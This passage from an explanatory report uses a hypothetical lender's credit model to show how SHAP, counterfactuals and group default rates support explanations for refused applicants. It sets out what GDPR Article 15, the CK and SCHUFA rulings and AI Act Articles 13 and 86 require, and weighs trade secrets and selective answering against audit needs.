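| Why did the model advise refusal? (Bob) | Compared with the average approved applicant: income −0.8, debt −0.5, late payment −0.8 | SHAP, run on the surrogate | The surrogate matched the model's verdict on all 950 files outside the affected postcodes, but on only 10 of 50 inside them | With explanations, officers rejected 4 of 20 wrong recommendations; without, 12 of 20. No test with applicants | Whether applicants understand the answer; why someone added the postcode rule |
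| What would have got me approved? (Bob) | An income of 57.5 or a debt of 16 | Counterfactual, limited to changes Bob could make | The model gave each changed file a score of 0, which means approval | None | Whether the change would make Bob likelier to repay; whether the model will be the same when he reapplies |
| For which applicants is it often wrong? (Loan officer) | Self-employed borrowers: 33% defaulted | Default rates by group, among approved applicants | An earlier figure of 20% failed when 66 of the next 200 defaulted | None | How many refused applicants would have repaid |

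The first row supports, at most, the claim that the formula behind the lender's reasons gave the model's verdict on all 950 files checked outside the affected postcodes, but on only 10 of the 50 checked inside them. The lender can't yet say that Bob's income, debt and late payment led to his refusal, because two formulas can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. To say that, it would have to change those figures in the model itself and record what happened. It also can't say that the explanations help officers catch the model's errors, because its own trial suggests the opposite.

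The second row supports a stronger sentence: "With an income of 57.5 or a debt of 16, and nothing else changed, the model that assessed Bob would have advised approval." There is little reason to doubt this, because the test did exactly what the answer describes. But the sentence applies only to Bob's file. The same income would not help someone who had his other figures but lived in an affected postcode.

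For the third row, the lender could write, "Of the latest 200 self-employed borrowers we approved, 66 defaulted, and we do not know how many of those we refused would have repaid." If these borrowers are typical, the true default rate could reasonably be between 27% and 40%.

To repeat the tests, an auditor also needs the model version, the settings (such as SHAP's baseline), the files used, the date of each test and the name of the person who ran it. Model cards and datasheets can supply some of the answers, but the lender has to add the tests. The lender should keep the results that went against it, such as the withdrawn 20%. If it deletes them, the auditor can't tell a figure that has passed several checks from one that recently replaced a failed figure.

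### What European law requires

Three provisions of EU law cover parts of the question bank. The first, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the long dispute among scholars over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Sceptics pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. Selbst and Powles replied that the regulation's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

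In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making works and of its result. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in profiling her. It also had to explain any difference between her real result and the one it had sent her.

The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough to comply, because people can't easily understand them. It suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a statement would answer the "What if" or "How to be that" questions in the 2020 bank.

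Such a statement may not always be enough. The Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. Telling Ann what income would have got her the loan, without mentioning her postcode, should therefore fail this requirement.

The GDPR provision applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the lender's officers make the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If the officers follow the model in 92 of 100 cases, as they did in the earlier trial, that ruling might cover Bob. His case is less certain than the SCHUFA case because the lender calculates its own scores.

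Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, even if those decisions aren't fully automated. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This organisation, the deployer, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes assessing creditworthiness.

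Article 13 of the same law benefits deployers rather than applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what a provider, the organisation that develops the system, must put in its instructions for use.

| Category | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), to the applicant | AI Act Article 86, to the applicant | AI Act Article 13, to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | The procedure and principles applied | The system's role in the procedure | No general account of the model's logic |
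| Why, Why not | The result, and which personal data the company used | The main elements of the decision | Where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output |
| What if, How to be that | Optional: may be enough to explain a profile | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| How to still be this | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Input (training data) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | When appropriate, information about the input or training data |
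| Output | Significance and likely consequences | Not mentioned | Where applicable, how to interpret and use the output |
| Performance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Accuracy, what may affect it and, when appropriate, results for particular groups |

These provisions give the applicant reasons and the deployer performance figures, but they don't clearly require the lender to tell Bob how often its model is wrong about people like him. He has a separate right to see the personal data the lender holds on him, which would let him correct a wrong debt figure, but that right doesn't cover the data used to train the model.

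These gaps matter most to someone who wants to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone don't make a decision contestable, and that the GDPR may entitle people to further evidence. Ann, for instance, might need to know how the model treated applicants with the same figures in other postcodes. This reading of the GDPR goes beyond what the Court decided in CK's case.

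Article 86 may add little for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues in a commentary that the article "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also finds similar rights in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. Since the overlap is unsettled, Bob would be sensible to cite both the GDPR and Article 86. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, advises citing both.

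### When the AI Act's duties begin

The GDPR right already applies, but the AI Act's dates have changed. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The date for systems in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems covered by EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

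Article 86 was not postponed, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113*. It probably doesn't help Bob yet, because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep an old model outside Article 86 for years by not significantly changing its design, though public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030.

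Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready. It advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

### Reasons for withholding an answer

A lender may have good reasons to withhold some answers, and a simple calculation shows that the risk to trade secrets is real. Suppose a competitor knows that the lender uses a linear formula with three features and collects three exact answers:

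- Bob would be approved with an income of 57.5.
- Bob would be approved with a debt of 16.
- His neighbour would stay approved with a debt of up to 32.

Each answer describes a file exactly at the cut-off. If the weights for income, debt and late payments are a, b and c, and d is a constant, then

57.5a + 30b + c + d = 0,
40a + 16b + c + d = 0,
40a + 32b + d = 0.

The solution is b = −1.25a, c = −20a and d = 0. Setting a to 0.04 gives the lender's weights of −0.05 and −0.8, and any other positive value of a would give the same decisions. The competitor could now copy every decision except those that depend on the postcode rule. The lender could make this harder by rounding its answers, for instance by telling Bob that an income of about 60 would have been enough.

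Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. The Court of Justice ruled that a company can't decide this for itself and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret.

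The same procedure applies when an answer contains other people's data. An explanation that shows Bob a similar applicant reveals something about that person, and Bob may recognise them from the figures even without a name, for example if they are his neighbour. The lender could instead describe a group of applicants, or give the individual files only to the authority.

Companies also worry about gaming, which means changing a file to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. For example, Bob might move a loan into his partner's name. The Court did not discuss gaming in CK's case. The worry seems reasonable for fraud checks and for facts that applicants report without proof. But it is a poor reason to hide the effect of debt from Bob, since a lender would want him to pay off debt, and it doesn't justify hiding a postcode rule either.

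A withheld answer should still have a row in the audit record. The lender can use it to note what it has withheld, from whom and on what grounds, and which authority or auditor has seen the full answer.

### Selective answering

A provider can mislead people without giving any false answers, by answering the easy questions and omitting the damaging ones. The lender might publish the model's purpose, the size of its training data and the meaning of its cut-off, but never list all the features the model uses. It can also answer a single question selectively, for instance by publishing the overall default rate but not the much higher rate for self-employed people. A lender that chooses its questions after seeing the answers can always report complete coverage.

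When somebody else fixes the list in advance, each omission leaves a visible gap. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Vienna court drew up such a list. Dun & Bradstreet was to supply, at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these answers. A similar list would expose the lender's postcode rule. Ann would see that the model used her address and how it affected her score, and the other scores would show whether people with her figures scored higher in other postcodes. But the Court of Justice did not require the expert's list in every case, and it objected to complex formulas, so disclosing one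 can't be enough by itself.

The Research Institute's manual gives consumers a ready-made letter with another fixed list of questions. Consumers can use it to ask how the AI system contributed to the decision, what the main reasons were, how and why the organisation weighted them as it did, and what consequences follow. Optional questions cover whether a person reviewed the decision and what its legal basis was. The question about weights seeks more detail than Article 86 explicitly requires, so a deployer might refuse to answer it, but that refusal would give the applicant something specific to complain about.

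Auditors and regulators already use lists of questions, such as the one in GAO's framework for US government audits, but none of them appears to have adopted the 2020 bank. To be used in an audit of a lender, the bank would need added questions about governance, such as who approved the model.

A provider can still avoid fully answering the questions on a fixed list. Article 13, for instance, requires performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and a provider with bad figures may decide that reporting them isn't appropriate. The people who write the list should therefore specify what counts as an answer, such as default rates for named groups with the number of borrowers in each. A provider that knows the questions can also prepare careful wording for the awkward ones, but the auditor can counter this by choosing which cases to ask about, such as Ann's.

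A complete record can still contain false answers, so the auditor has to test some of the answers. It makes sense to start with those that could do the most harm if wrong, then test a random sample of the rest.
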